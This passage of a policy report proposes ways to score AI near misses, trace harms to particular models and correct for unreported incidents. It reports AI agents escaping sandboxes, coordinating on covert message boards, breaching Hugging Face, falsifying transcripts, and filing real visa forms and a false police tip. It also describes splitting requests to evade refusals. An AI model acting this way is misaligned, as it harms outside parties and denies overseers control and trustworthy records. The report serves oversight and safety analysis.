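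Safeguards make a lack of reported misuse harder to interpret. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026, and all the misuse cases in its September report involved weaker models, apart from one distillation case. The stronger models' safeguards may have worked, the public could not use Mythos, and some misuse may have gone undetected. None of these explanations implies that the models lack dangerous abilities. The record can even be misleading. In the bird flu researcher's case, the classifiers pushed the work onto weaker models, so the only evidence it left was of weak help.

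A capability threshold usually concerns what a model could do without its safeguards, so a year with little reported misuse is a poor reason to lower the model's risk classification. It may be better evidence that the safeguards work, but only if the developer knows that people tried to get past them.

### What companies change after a takedown

After the espionage case, Anthropic banned the accounts, expanded its detection, improved its cyber classifiers and began prototyping systems to spot autonomous attacks early. These steps changed its safeguards but not the model's risk classification. Takedowns are useful for improving safeguards because they often show exactly how someone got past them. In an Iranian case from the September 2026 report, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but was less reliable when the user split the work into small pieces. That is a fault in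 the safeguards whether or not the user gained much.

Like OpenAI with Astra, Anthropic cited tests as its reason for tightening protections on some of its strongest models. It says its tests clearly showed that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It could no longer give that assurance for its newer models, so it released Fable 5 with stronger safeguards.

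A takedown can still affect a classification indirectly by showing a company what to test. Alongside its reports of people using Claude to develop software for rockets and drones, Anthropic introduced new tests of models' ability to help with conventional weapons and with finding targets, as well as new classifiers for weapons development. One group in Yemen had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The fault may have been in the hardware or the group's own work, so the failed launch does not show that the model lacked the necessary ability. Anthropic can test for that ability by giving the model similar guidance problems in simulation, with its safeguards off.

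## Collecting and weighing near misses

A takedown before a user has hurt anyone is one kind of near miss. Industries with rare disasters study near misses because they have few accidents to learn from, and because a fault may cause a scare before it causes a disaster. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the fault after about 20 minutes, and the fuel survived, partly because the reactor was running at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to warn other plants, but it hadn't done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there made the same mistake and took more than two hours to stop the leak, and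 about half the core melted.

### The nuclear regulator's method

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run an Accident Sequence Precursor programme since 1979 to identify near misses. Plant owners must report certain faults and events. For each one that looks serious, NRC analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had already failed.

Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) use a computer model of the plant that sets out the chains of failures that could damage the reactor core. They mark the equipment that failed as failed and give everything else its usual chance of failing, even if it worked on the day, because a backup pump that started this time might not start next time. The NRC calls an event a precursor if the resulting chance of core damage is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least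 one in a thousand.

The scores can be added up:

expected accidents = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ,

where each *p* is the score of one event. If the remaining barriers fail independently of one another, *p* is the product of their failure rates.

Suppose an AI developer records two groups of near misses in a year. Three events had only one barrier left, which fails 10% of the time. Each scores 0.1, so together they add 0.3 expected accidents. Another hundred events had three such barriers left, which fail independently. Each scores 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, so together they add 0.1. A plain count would make the second group look 33 times as important, although it adds a third as many expected accidents.

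The scores also help in choosing repairs. Adding one more independent barrier of the same quality would cut the first group's total from 0.3 to 0.03, while preventing half of the hundred events would lower their total by only 0.05.

The method also covers faults that have not yet led to an accident. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a cavity into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a lining less than a centimetre thick to hold the pressure. No accident had begun, so the NRC estimated how much the cavity had raised the chance of core damage while it was there. The estimated increase was about 0.006, six times the threshold for a significant precursor.

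The phone app that engineers never connected to the biological weapons classifier, in the earlier invented example, is a fault of this kind. Suppose the gap lasted three months and that a tenth of the example's 20 serious attackers a year use the app. About 0.5 attempts would then fall within the gap. If a check on new accounts misses 10% of these people, and the uplift is five percentage points as before, the gap adds

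0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.0025

expected attacks. That is a quarter of the developer's tolerance of 0.01 a year, even if it turns out that nobody tried.

Such scores are hard to check against experience because no US commercial reactor has had a core damage accident since Three Mile Island. They are more reliable for ranking events than for forecasting the number of accidents.

### The signals before the Hugging Face breach

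The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, whose legal status is still in dispute, had several precursors, which OpenAI dated in a technical report published on 26 August. Many of OpenAI's agents were supposed to work without internet access or contact with one another, but they shared an internal service for installing software. The agents used this service as a message board and later as a route to the internet.

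| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave notes for one another, then reach the internet | An internal team, in late May | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know its significance |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service | On-call staff, after a security alert on 27 June | Staff advise that the test run need not stop |
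| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service | Incident responders | They take it offline, revoke the agents' credentials and rebuild it; hacking evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | Nobody at OpenAI until the investigation that began on 19 July | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which discloses the breach on 16 July | OpenAI makes the connection on 20 July and stops the evaluations |

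OpenAI thus had 46 days between the first unauthorised internet access and the break-in. Different teams knew different parts of what had happened. The team that watched the agents in May had seen the messages and the internet access. The on-call staff in June had traced the alert to ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation, and knew that the agents were using a message board. But the leaders who dealt with the outage in July did not understand that the agents were communicating, so they treated a compromised server as the whole problem. On 17 July OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

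A precursor score might have changed the decision on 27 June. Suppose someone had put a 20% chance on the agents going on to attack an outside company, and a 50% chance on nobody stopping them in time. The event would have scored 0.1. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the score would have been 0.01, and caution would have meant delaying a test. However, these estimates are made with hindsight. A hacking evaluation is bound to set off security alerts, and a fair judgement of the on-call staff would depend on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless.

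OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published the same day, makes the stronger claim that they "should" have.

Outsiders have checked only part of this history. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July. It does not cover the events in training or OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of who knew what in May and June is almost entirely OpenAI's. METR's investigators, who included a researcher from Redwood Research, found that in the last stage more than 50 agents joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. About 1,200 eventually took part and sent over 70,000 messages and files.

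Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. According to METR, the attack grew out of attempts to fool the automated scorer, and the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Impossible tasks are a mundane fault in a test, and a developer can count them long before an agent leaves its sandbox.

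When OpenAI later reviewed the model's training, it also found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the runs, and that some had earned rewards for it. OpenAI could have charted this rise, which is the kind of indicator Hopkins recommends, but measured it only after the breach.

OpenAI has since written a rule that it expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The rule makes near misses a trigger, sets a time limit that an auditor can check, and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. On 27 June, staff had traced the alert to real activity, so under this rule they would have had to stop the run if someone had classed the alert as severe. OpenAI is still developing the framework that will define severity levels.

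OpenAI also reports that its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. These monitors were not running on the evaluations in July. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve the monitors, so they may do worse on a kind of misbehaviour that nobody has studied.

### Visa forms and a false police tip

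Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reviews smaller events and sorts them into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites (some belonging to US government agencies), getting around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Anthropic considers these events much less serious than its models' four earlier break-ins and describes their impact as minimal.

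In one case, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there (Hoefer, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, 2026). It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip*, 2026). The department had not processed any of them when they came to light.

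In another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a made-up eyewitness account. The police did not notice because the notification email went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police in early October.

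The tip therefore went undiscovered for 72 days. More than four months passed between the first visa application and Anthropic's public report. One of the four break-ins took place in January, and Anthropic found it only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A developer that adds up its near misses each quarter would have left that event out of two totals. It should record when each event happened and when it was discovered, and correct old totals when late cases turn up. Otherwise the most recent quarter will nearly always look safer than it was.

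The 20 applications should count as a single entry, because one fault seems to explain them all. The gap between May and August still matters, because if Anthropic had found the first application within a few weeks, it could have fixed the test before the model filed 19 more.

The false tip is harder to score. A spam filter stopped it, but that filter was not installed to keep false witness accounts out of murder inquiries, and nobody knows how often it would catch such a message. A detective who read the tip might have checked the story and dismissed it, or spent weeks on it. A cautious scorer would ignore the spam filter and consider only how often detectives act on false tips. The events in which a model ran commands on an outsider's server belong in Tier 2 of the four-tier scheme above, however little damage they did, so they do not count as near misses.

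### Barriers that fail together

Multiplying failure rates is correct only if the barriers fail independently. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to check for air leaks and set fire to the material around some electrical cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems at once, because their cables ran through the same place.

Even a small chance that one cause defeats every barrier can outweigh everything else in the calculation. In the earlier example, a hundred events each have three barriers left, and each barrier fails 10% of the time. If a single cause defeats all three in 2% of cases, the chance that all three fail is about 2%, and the hundred events add about two expected accidents. A developer that wrongly assumed the barriers fail independently would calculate a 0.1% chance and 0.1 expected accidents, underestimating the danger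 about twentyfold.

AI safeguards have many shared weaknesses. OpenAI's products have misuse classifiers, instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI removed all three of these nominally separate barriers in one decision, to measure the models' full ability in its July evaluations. During the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the agents read 956 stored secrets. Sabin (2026) points out in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. An intruder who can read those credentials may be able to defeat both prevention and detection. OpenAI now says that each security goal needs several overlapping, independent controls.

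### Models that adapt

An NRC analyst can assume that a pump's failure rate is much the same after an event as before it. A developer can't assume this about a safeguard that its model has already defeated once, because models, unlike pumps, can learn from such events. OpenAI rebuilt its service on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July agents had found another route to the internet and another way to leave messages. The model mainly responsible was trained during the weeks when an earlier message board and unauthorised internet access were available, so near misses that nobody dealt with had probably made the next one more likely.

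Repeated attempts matter here as they do for jailbreaks. If a thousand agents each independently try once to get past a barrier that stops 99.9% of attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. If that agent can tell the others how, the barrier no longer stops any of them. The score should therefore use the chance that the barrier holds against the whole group for the entire run.

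Models can also corrupt the evidence. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI wrote that no such attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements could be true if METR and OpenAI looked at different records. The safest logs for scoring a near miss are those the model cannot write to.

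### Tests and ordinary use

Near misses from deliberately difficult tests can't simply be added to those from ordinary work. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. The nine runs should count because they affected outsiders. But the 21% applies only to that set-up, and ten times as many runs would probably have produced about ten times as many events.

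As with the sandbox tests described earlier, the set-up can greatly change the result. In the test that OpenAI built after the breach, adding the instructions and software from its ChatGPT product could reduce the rate of attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A hundred near misses in an evaluation without these additions might correspond to fewer than one in the product. A developer should keep separate totals for adversarial tests, internal work and customers' use, and record which safeguards were on.

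Developers can replay a near miss in a sealed environment and measure how often the remaining safeguard fails, whereas nuclear engineers can't rerun an accident to see whether the backup pump would have started. OpenAI did something similar when it ran its action-reviewing model over records of the July attack and found that the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A failure rate measured this way would not apply to a model that has learned a new approach.

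A developer could score near misses in powers of ten, since a score such as 0.037 would be falsely precise. It would multiply the score by 0.1 for each remaining barrier that it has tested and has reason to think independent, and give no credit for luck. Two reviewers' scores would then usually differ by no more than a factor of ten, which is close enough to decide whether an event deserves an urgent response.

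### Who collects near misses now

No regulator yet collects reports of AI near misses the way the NRC collects reports of reactor events. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* is the nearest thing in the United States. It is voluntary guidance published in October 2026 by NIST, the federal standards institute, and two security agencies, NSA and CISA. It uses the government's term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise their operator's rules or safeguards. A "control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

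These definitions don't match the ones a misuse trigger needs. An agent that leaves its sandbox without affecting any outsider may already have caused a control incident, but the same event would be a near miss under the four-tier scheme. The guidance also leaves out actions that an adversary directs. If a criminal tricks a model into writing an exploit and a classifier blocks it at the last moment, the event is not a control near miss under that guidance.

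The guidance advises companies to set criteria and severity scores for near misses, but lists severity scores among the areas for future work. It therefore has no equivalent of the NRC's method yet. Each company can invent its own scale, and results from different companies couldn't be added together.

Hoefer reports that the agencies have created channels for companies to share information about incidents and near misses. The White House's Super Intelligence Force said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the process. NIST held a workshop on the subject in May with more than 400 participants. Its summary, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still listed sharing incident information as future work in November. In Europe, the code of practice mentions near misses but gives no method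 for scoring them.

Most of the collecting therefore happens inside the companies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects in real time when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Each alert records a near miss and the barrier that stopped it. Anthropic also searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found models making use of misconfigured sandboxes, though none of these cases compromised an outside system. These are faults like the cavity in the Davis-Besse lid, and a developer could score them the same way.

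Searching old records takes a lot of sifting. Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for break-ins, and a first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A search for near misses would have to rely on subtler signs and would probably flag far more transcripts.

The NRC scores events itself, using comparable models for every plant. AI developers mostly score their own, and outsiders see the evidence by invitation. OpenAI set the dates that METR could investigate and could redact non-public information, although METR reported that, apart from what it noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's investigators also said they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting. Hoefer notes that a candid account of a failure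 is also useful to someone suing the company, which is why some reporting schemes offer immunity.

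## Tracing a harm to a particular model

Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI told the public its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach five days after Hugging Face disclosed it. OpenAI could make the connection because it had run the agents itself and kept records. When a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital, the developer may not know that its model was involved, and the hospital has no records to search.

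If a trigger counts harm from one developer's models, someone has to answer four questions about each event:

1. Did AI play a part?
2. Which model was it?
3. Who was running the model, and for which user?
4. Would the harm have happened anyway?

### Did AI play a part?

The best evidence is a record of the attacker's conversation with the model, either on a computer that police seize from the attacker or in the logs of the company that ran the model. Malicious software sometimes contains evidence too. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's cyber emergency team, described a program called LameHug that sent written instructions to a language model and ran the commands it returned. The instructions were in the program's code, which showed that the attackers had used AI.

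Most AI-assisted attacks leave nothing like this with the victim. A phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it, and an attacker can edit out any telltale signs. Speed can be a clue, as in the rapid theft of login details that Google described, but ordinary scripts are fast too.

### Which model was it?

LameHug's code also named its model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba had released with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. A program that calls a model while it runs has to contain the model's address, and often an access key, whereas one that a model only helped to write doesn't need either.

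A chat app on a suspect's laptop may show only a brand name, which may not identify the model because many apps run on another company's model and some switch between several. The exact version matters because one developer's models differ in ability and safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers had limited the bird flu researcher to two of the company's weaker models, so a record listing only "Claude" would have overstated the help available.

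To check whether its model was used in a cyberattack, a developer can search its logs for a piece of the malware or the victim's name. The search is less useful if the attacker divided the work between several models, because each developer may then find only a harmless-looking fragment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signs of an incident may be spread across cloud providers, partner companies and app makers, none of which can see all of them.

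The developer of an open-weight model often has no logs of its use. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, therefore want incident reporting to cover everyone who deploys a model as well as its developer. They cite a University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models running locally could power a worm, a program that spreads between machines, and let it adapt its strategy as it spread. If such a worm carried a copy of its model, investigators could compare that file with the published one and identify the model with more certainty than in most cases, though an attacker could prevent an exact match by retraining the model first.

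### Who was running it?

The developer, a cloud company and an app maker may all run the same model with different safeguards and records. LameHug reached Alibaba's model through a Hugging Face service, so Hugging Face, not Alibaba, could cancel the attackers' access keys.

The developer can usually trace a key to an account, and the account to payment details and internet addresses. But criminals also use keys stolen from legitimate customers. Resellers buy access and pass on requests from many people, so the developer sees one busy account. The developer then needs the reseller's records to find the person responsible, and the reseller may not have kept any.

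Companies can have good reasons to delete logs, such as protecting customers' privacy, and some business customers insist that a provider store nothing. Anthropic found Claude's false murder tip in its logs 72 days after the model submitted it, which would have been impossible if the company had deleted its logs after 30 days. Surviving logs may also be wrong. METR, for example, found transcripts that OpenAI's agents had falsified. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, gives models an incentive to mislead investigators.

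GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends requiring more reliable agent attribution, along with rules on what data developers must preserve. One way to attribute an agent's actions is for the company running it to sign each of its requests to a website with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key, so its owner knows which company to contact, and that company can look up the model, the user and the task. With such a system, the State Department could have traced the 20 false visa applications to Anthropic as soon as anyone looked at them.

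Identifiers work best for accidents like that one, in which the operator has nothing to hide. A criminal running an open-weight model won't attach an identifier, and an agent that escapes its sandbox may act without its usual one through a machine it has taken over.

### What public databases record

Public databases have little of the evidence needed to trace a harm to a particular model. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), the AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor draw on news articles, and their entries lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools an agent used. A news story may name ChatGPT without identifying the model behind it. One classification scheme in the AI Incident Database labels the underlying technology, but a label such as "transformer neural network" describes nearly every large language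 model. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of the database's classification schemes to all of its entries.

Before using such a database, an auditor should take a random sample of, say, 200 entries and count how many identify a model version. If 40 do, the share in the whole database is probably between 14% and 26%. The auditor should also check which models those entries name, because journalists may be more likely to name a famous product, in which case a count by model would partly reflect how well known each product is.

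Official reports could make this tracing easier, but their contents vary. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's template has fields for a product's registration number and software version, while the OECD's framework covers interactions between several systems and distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors. Arnold and Llerena note that US state laws require reports to include little more than a date and a short summary.

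The database scheme that labels technologies has one feature worth copying, which is that it marks each label as "known" or "potential". A developer could go further and record probabilities. Suppose it learns of ten AI-assisted break-ins and puts the chance that its own model was involved at 90% for three of them, 50% for two and 10% for five. The expected number involving its model is

3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 4.2.

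If it counted only the near-certain cases, it would record three.

### Would the harm have happened anyway?

Even perfect logs cannot answer this, because they record only what happened with the model. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how many lung cancers are due to smoking, and they use a measure called the attributable fraction:

attributable fraction = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁,

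where *p*₁ is the chance of success with the model and *p*₀ is the chance without it. The difference between them is the uplift, *u* in the earlier formula. Suppose that *p*₁ is 3% and *p*₀ is 2%. Of 1,000 attackers with the model 30 succeed, and 20 would have succeeded without it. The model is therefore responsible for ten of the 30 successes, or one third, although nobody can tell which ten.

The attributable fraction depends on what counts as a success. The gang robs 40 companies a month with AI instead of four. If success means robbing at least one company a month, the fraction is zero. If each robbery counts as a success, the fraction is (40 − 4) / 40, or 90%. A trigger meant to limit harm to victims should count each robbery.

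The fraction also depends heavily on *p*₀, which is harder to estimate. If *p*₀ were 1% instead of 2%, the fraction would double to two thirds, and if it were 2.5%, the fraction would fall to one sixth. Comparing real attackers who use a model with those who don't is unreliable, since the two groups may differ in skill. A controlled trial avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to work with or without the model on a safe imitation of the task. But trial volunteers may be less persistent than criminals, and what they can do without the model changes as other tools improve.

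### How courts treat causation

Current lawsuits against AI developers mostly concern suicide and violence. These cases centre on users' conversations with a chatbot, so the model is usually easier to identify than in a cyberattack. Courts can also order a company to produce its logs. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a California judge told OpenAI in April 2026 to give a user's chat logs to the lawyers of a woman who said he was a danger to her. The main disputes are about the company's duties and whether its product caused the harm.

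In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, a mother blamed a role-playing chatbot app for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. To win her failure-to-warn claim, she would have had to show that the missing warning was a "proximate cause" of the death, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold the company responsible. She alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The judge let this claim and most of the others proceed, but at that stage a court has to treat the plaintiff's allegations as true. The case later settled, according to Futurism's *Bells Tolling*, so the court never decided whether the app caused the death.

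In the same ruling, the judge considered how far responsibility extends beyond the company that runs a chatbot. The mother had also sued Google, where the app's founders used to work. The judge wrote that Google would not count as a supplier if the app merely used technology similar to what Google had made public. But the judge let the claim go ahead because the mother alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app's design and provided computing power that the app could not have run without.

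OpenAI has argued that the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, would have happened without ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) describes the company's response to his family. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that, by his own account, he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using it. Neither point rules out that the chatbot made things worse, because a person already at risk may also be easier to harm.

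One event can also raise several questions of causation. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions, and the two estates sued separately. In April 2026 a federal judge ruled that the mother's case was not a reason to dismiss or pause the son's. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that the ruling treats the cause of her death and the cause of his as separate questions. The judge did not decide either one.

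California courts ask whether a defendant was a "substantial factor" in bringing about the harm, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. This test can cover cases in which either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm by itself. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, neither can escape liability by pointing to the other's fire.

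A court's standard of proof would still be a poor standard for a trigger. In a civil case, the plaintiff generally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Some US courts have applied this to toxic chemicals by looking for evidence that exposure at least doubled the risk, meaning an attributable fraction of at least one half. In the example above the fraction is one third, so each of the 30 victims could lose in court even though the model was responsible for ten of the attacks. For a trigger, it is enough to show that stronger safeguards would probably prevent about ten attacks, without identifying the ten victims.

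### When rivals offer the same help

For a single developer, *p*₀ is the attacker's chance of success without *its* model, and that attacker may simply use another company's. Suppose three developers offer equally useful models, so that an attacker who loses access to one still has a 3% chance with either of the others. The attributable fraction for each developer is then

(3% − 3%) / 3% = 0.

Each can correctly calculate that it would prevent nothing by acting alone, although the three models together are responsible for ten attacks a year:

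| Developers that block the help | Successful attacks a year | Prevented by the latest developer to act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | – |
| One | 30 | 0 |
| Two | 30 | 0 |
| All three | 20 | 10 |

If all three developers rely on this calculation, the ten attacks continue indefinitely. Preventing them requires all three to act, even though only the last developer's action appears to have any effect. Game theorists divide credit for a joint result by averaging each participant's effect over every possible order of acting (the Shapley value). By this method, each developer is credited with preventing 3.3 attacks.

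Rivals' models are rarely perfect substitutes, either. Suppose each developer has a third of the 1,000 attackers, and a fifth of those it blocks give up on AI instead of switching to a rival. A developer acting alone would prevent about two attacks every three years. It would prevent more while its model was the best available, because blocked attackers would have no equally good alternative.

The argument is stronger when an equally useful open-weight model is already available, since nobody can recall the copies. One company's safeguards may then burden legitimate users more than they help victims, and money spent on fixing vulnerable software could do more good. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it doesn't meaningfully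 increase the overall risk of severe harm. Without that condition, any developer could cite the least careful company in the industry as a reason to relax its own safeguards.

### Own-model and any-model triggers

A trigger can count only harm that investigators trace to the developer's own models, or it can count harm from any model of similar ability.

The own-model design is useful because the developer controls the safeguards, and each traced case shows it what to repair. A careful company also doesn't have to act because of a rival's carelessness. But the design depends on investigators identifying the model involved. Suppose five equally popular developers must each act if five serious break-ins in a year are traced to their own models, and AI plays a part in 30 across the industry, or six per developer on average. If investigators can identify the model in only 40% of cases, the average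 developer will record 2.4, and most of the five won't have to act. The design also favours companies that keep poor records, and it would hardly ever apply to a developer that releases open weights and never sees how people use them.

An any-model trigger set at 20 break-ins across the industry would apply to all five developers in that example, even if nobody identified a single model. It can also prompt a developer to act before its own users have hurt anyone. Something similar happened informally in 2026. Soon after OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face became public, developers identified similar incidents at other firms that had gone undiscovered or undisclosed, according to Matias and Zhang. A rule could have required every developer to search for such incidents. Because the trigger applies to all developers at once, it also weakens the excuse that attackers will just switch to a rival.

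The main difficulty with this design is defining "similar ability". The rule could cover models that have crossed the same capability threshold, or that score within a set margin of each other on the same test with their safeguards off. If nobody knows which model the attackers used, investigators would have to judge what ability the attack required. The design can also be unfair, since a developer whose safeguards already work might have to pay for new ones. One popular open-weight model could keep the count above the limit for years, whatever the other developers did.

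Much of this unfairness disappears if harm from another company's model triggers a test instead of automatic restrictions. The developer would give its own model the attacker's requests, and some variations on them, in a sealed environment with its normal safeguards on. If the model helped, the developer would have to strengthen its safeguards. Otherwise, it would record the result and carry on. Harm traced to the developer's own model would require stronger safeguards without a test. The test could take days, whereas tracing an attack may take months or fail altogether. But it would work only if whoever discovered the attack shared the attacker's prompts or enough detail to reconstruct them.

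## Correcting for incidents nobody detected or reported

Investigators can trace an incident to a model only if someone has noticed the incident in the first place. It reaches the public only if the people who noticed it also report it to their colleagues and the company then publishes it. Some events drop out at each stage, so a simple model multiplies the chances:

public count = *E* × *d* × *r* × *p*.

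Here *E* is the number of events that happened, *d* is the chance that the developer detects an event, *r* is the chance that staff report a detected event internally, and *p* is the chance that the developer publishes a reported event. If 200 events happen in a year and *d*, *r* and *p* are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.25, the developer detects 80 events, records 40 in its incident log and publishes ten.

If the developer then installs better monitors and *d* doubles to 0.8, it will publish 20 events, although nobody has suffered more harm. It would also publish 20 if it kept the old monitors and the number of events doubled to 400. An outsider who sees the count rise from ten to 20 can't tell which happened. A fall is just as ambiguous, because a company that cuts its investigations team will soon appear to have fewer incidents.

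In principle, anyone who knows the three chances can estimate the number of real events by dividing the number of public events by the product of the chances. With ten public events and a product of 0.05, that gives 200. But errors in the chances multiply too, so if each could be a quarter higher or lower than the developer thinks, the real number could be anywhere from about 100 to about 470. A trigger based on the developer's internal log at least removes *p* from the calculation.

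*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists six stages an incident must pass to enter a public database. The harm has to be detectable, someone has to recognise that AI played a part, a record has to survive, the record has to reach someone who will report it, the database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Differences at each stage compound into a large detection bias. If a dramatic incident has a 90% chance of passing each stage, it has a 53% chance of ending up in the database. A quiet one with a 50% chance at each stage has a 1.6% chance. The database would then contain about 34 dramatic incidents for every quiet one if both were equally common.

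### Underreporting in workplaces and medicine

Other fields have measured how much their records miss, usually by comparing a routine reporting system with a second source. In Sweden, employers must report workplace injuries to a national register, and many injured workers can also claim from an insurance company that employers' organisations and unions own. Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues (2021), in *Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries among precarious and non-precarious workers in Sweden*, matched the two sets of records for 2013. The register had 70,063 injuries, the insurer had 44,075, and 31,189 were in both. The size of the overlap implies about 99,000 injuries in total, by a method explained below. The official register therefore contained about 71% of them, and about 16,000 were in neither source. (The paper's text puts this last figure at 13,522, but the percentages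 in its tables match the higher one.)

Both sources missed an estimated 22.6% of injuries to workers in the most precarious jobs, compared with 15.0% for workers in standard jobs. They missed 18.1% of injuries that needed no hospital or specialist care, but only 3.4% of those that put someone in hospital.

American estimates vary much more. *Underreporting of workers' injuries or illnesses and contributing factors* (Kyung, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 20 studies of whether workers had reported an injury or illness to management or claimed compensation for it. The share who had not ranged from 20% to 91% across the studies. The lowest figure was for apprentice carpenters who had not reported an injury to management, and the highest was for nursing home staff who had not claimed compensation for back pain, so part of the range reflects what each study asked. Severity mattered here too.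 In one Michigan study, 74% of workers with a diagnosed repetitive strain condition had not claimed compensation, compared with 25% of those who had missed more than a week of work.

Medicine has a worse record. Many countries rely on doctors and others to report suspected side effects of drugs on their own initiative. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared such reports with the reactions researchers found through intensive data collection. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Any correction depends heavily on which rate is used, since 100 reports represent about 560 reactions if 82% go unreported and 5,000 if 98% do.

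Severe reactions often went unreported too. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin comes away in sheets. Only 4% of 674 episodes over six years reached the national reporting programme. Doctors could hardly have overlooked these patients, so the reports must mostly have been lost after the condition was noticed. AI regulators shouldn't assume they will hear about an incident just because it is serious.

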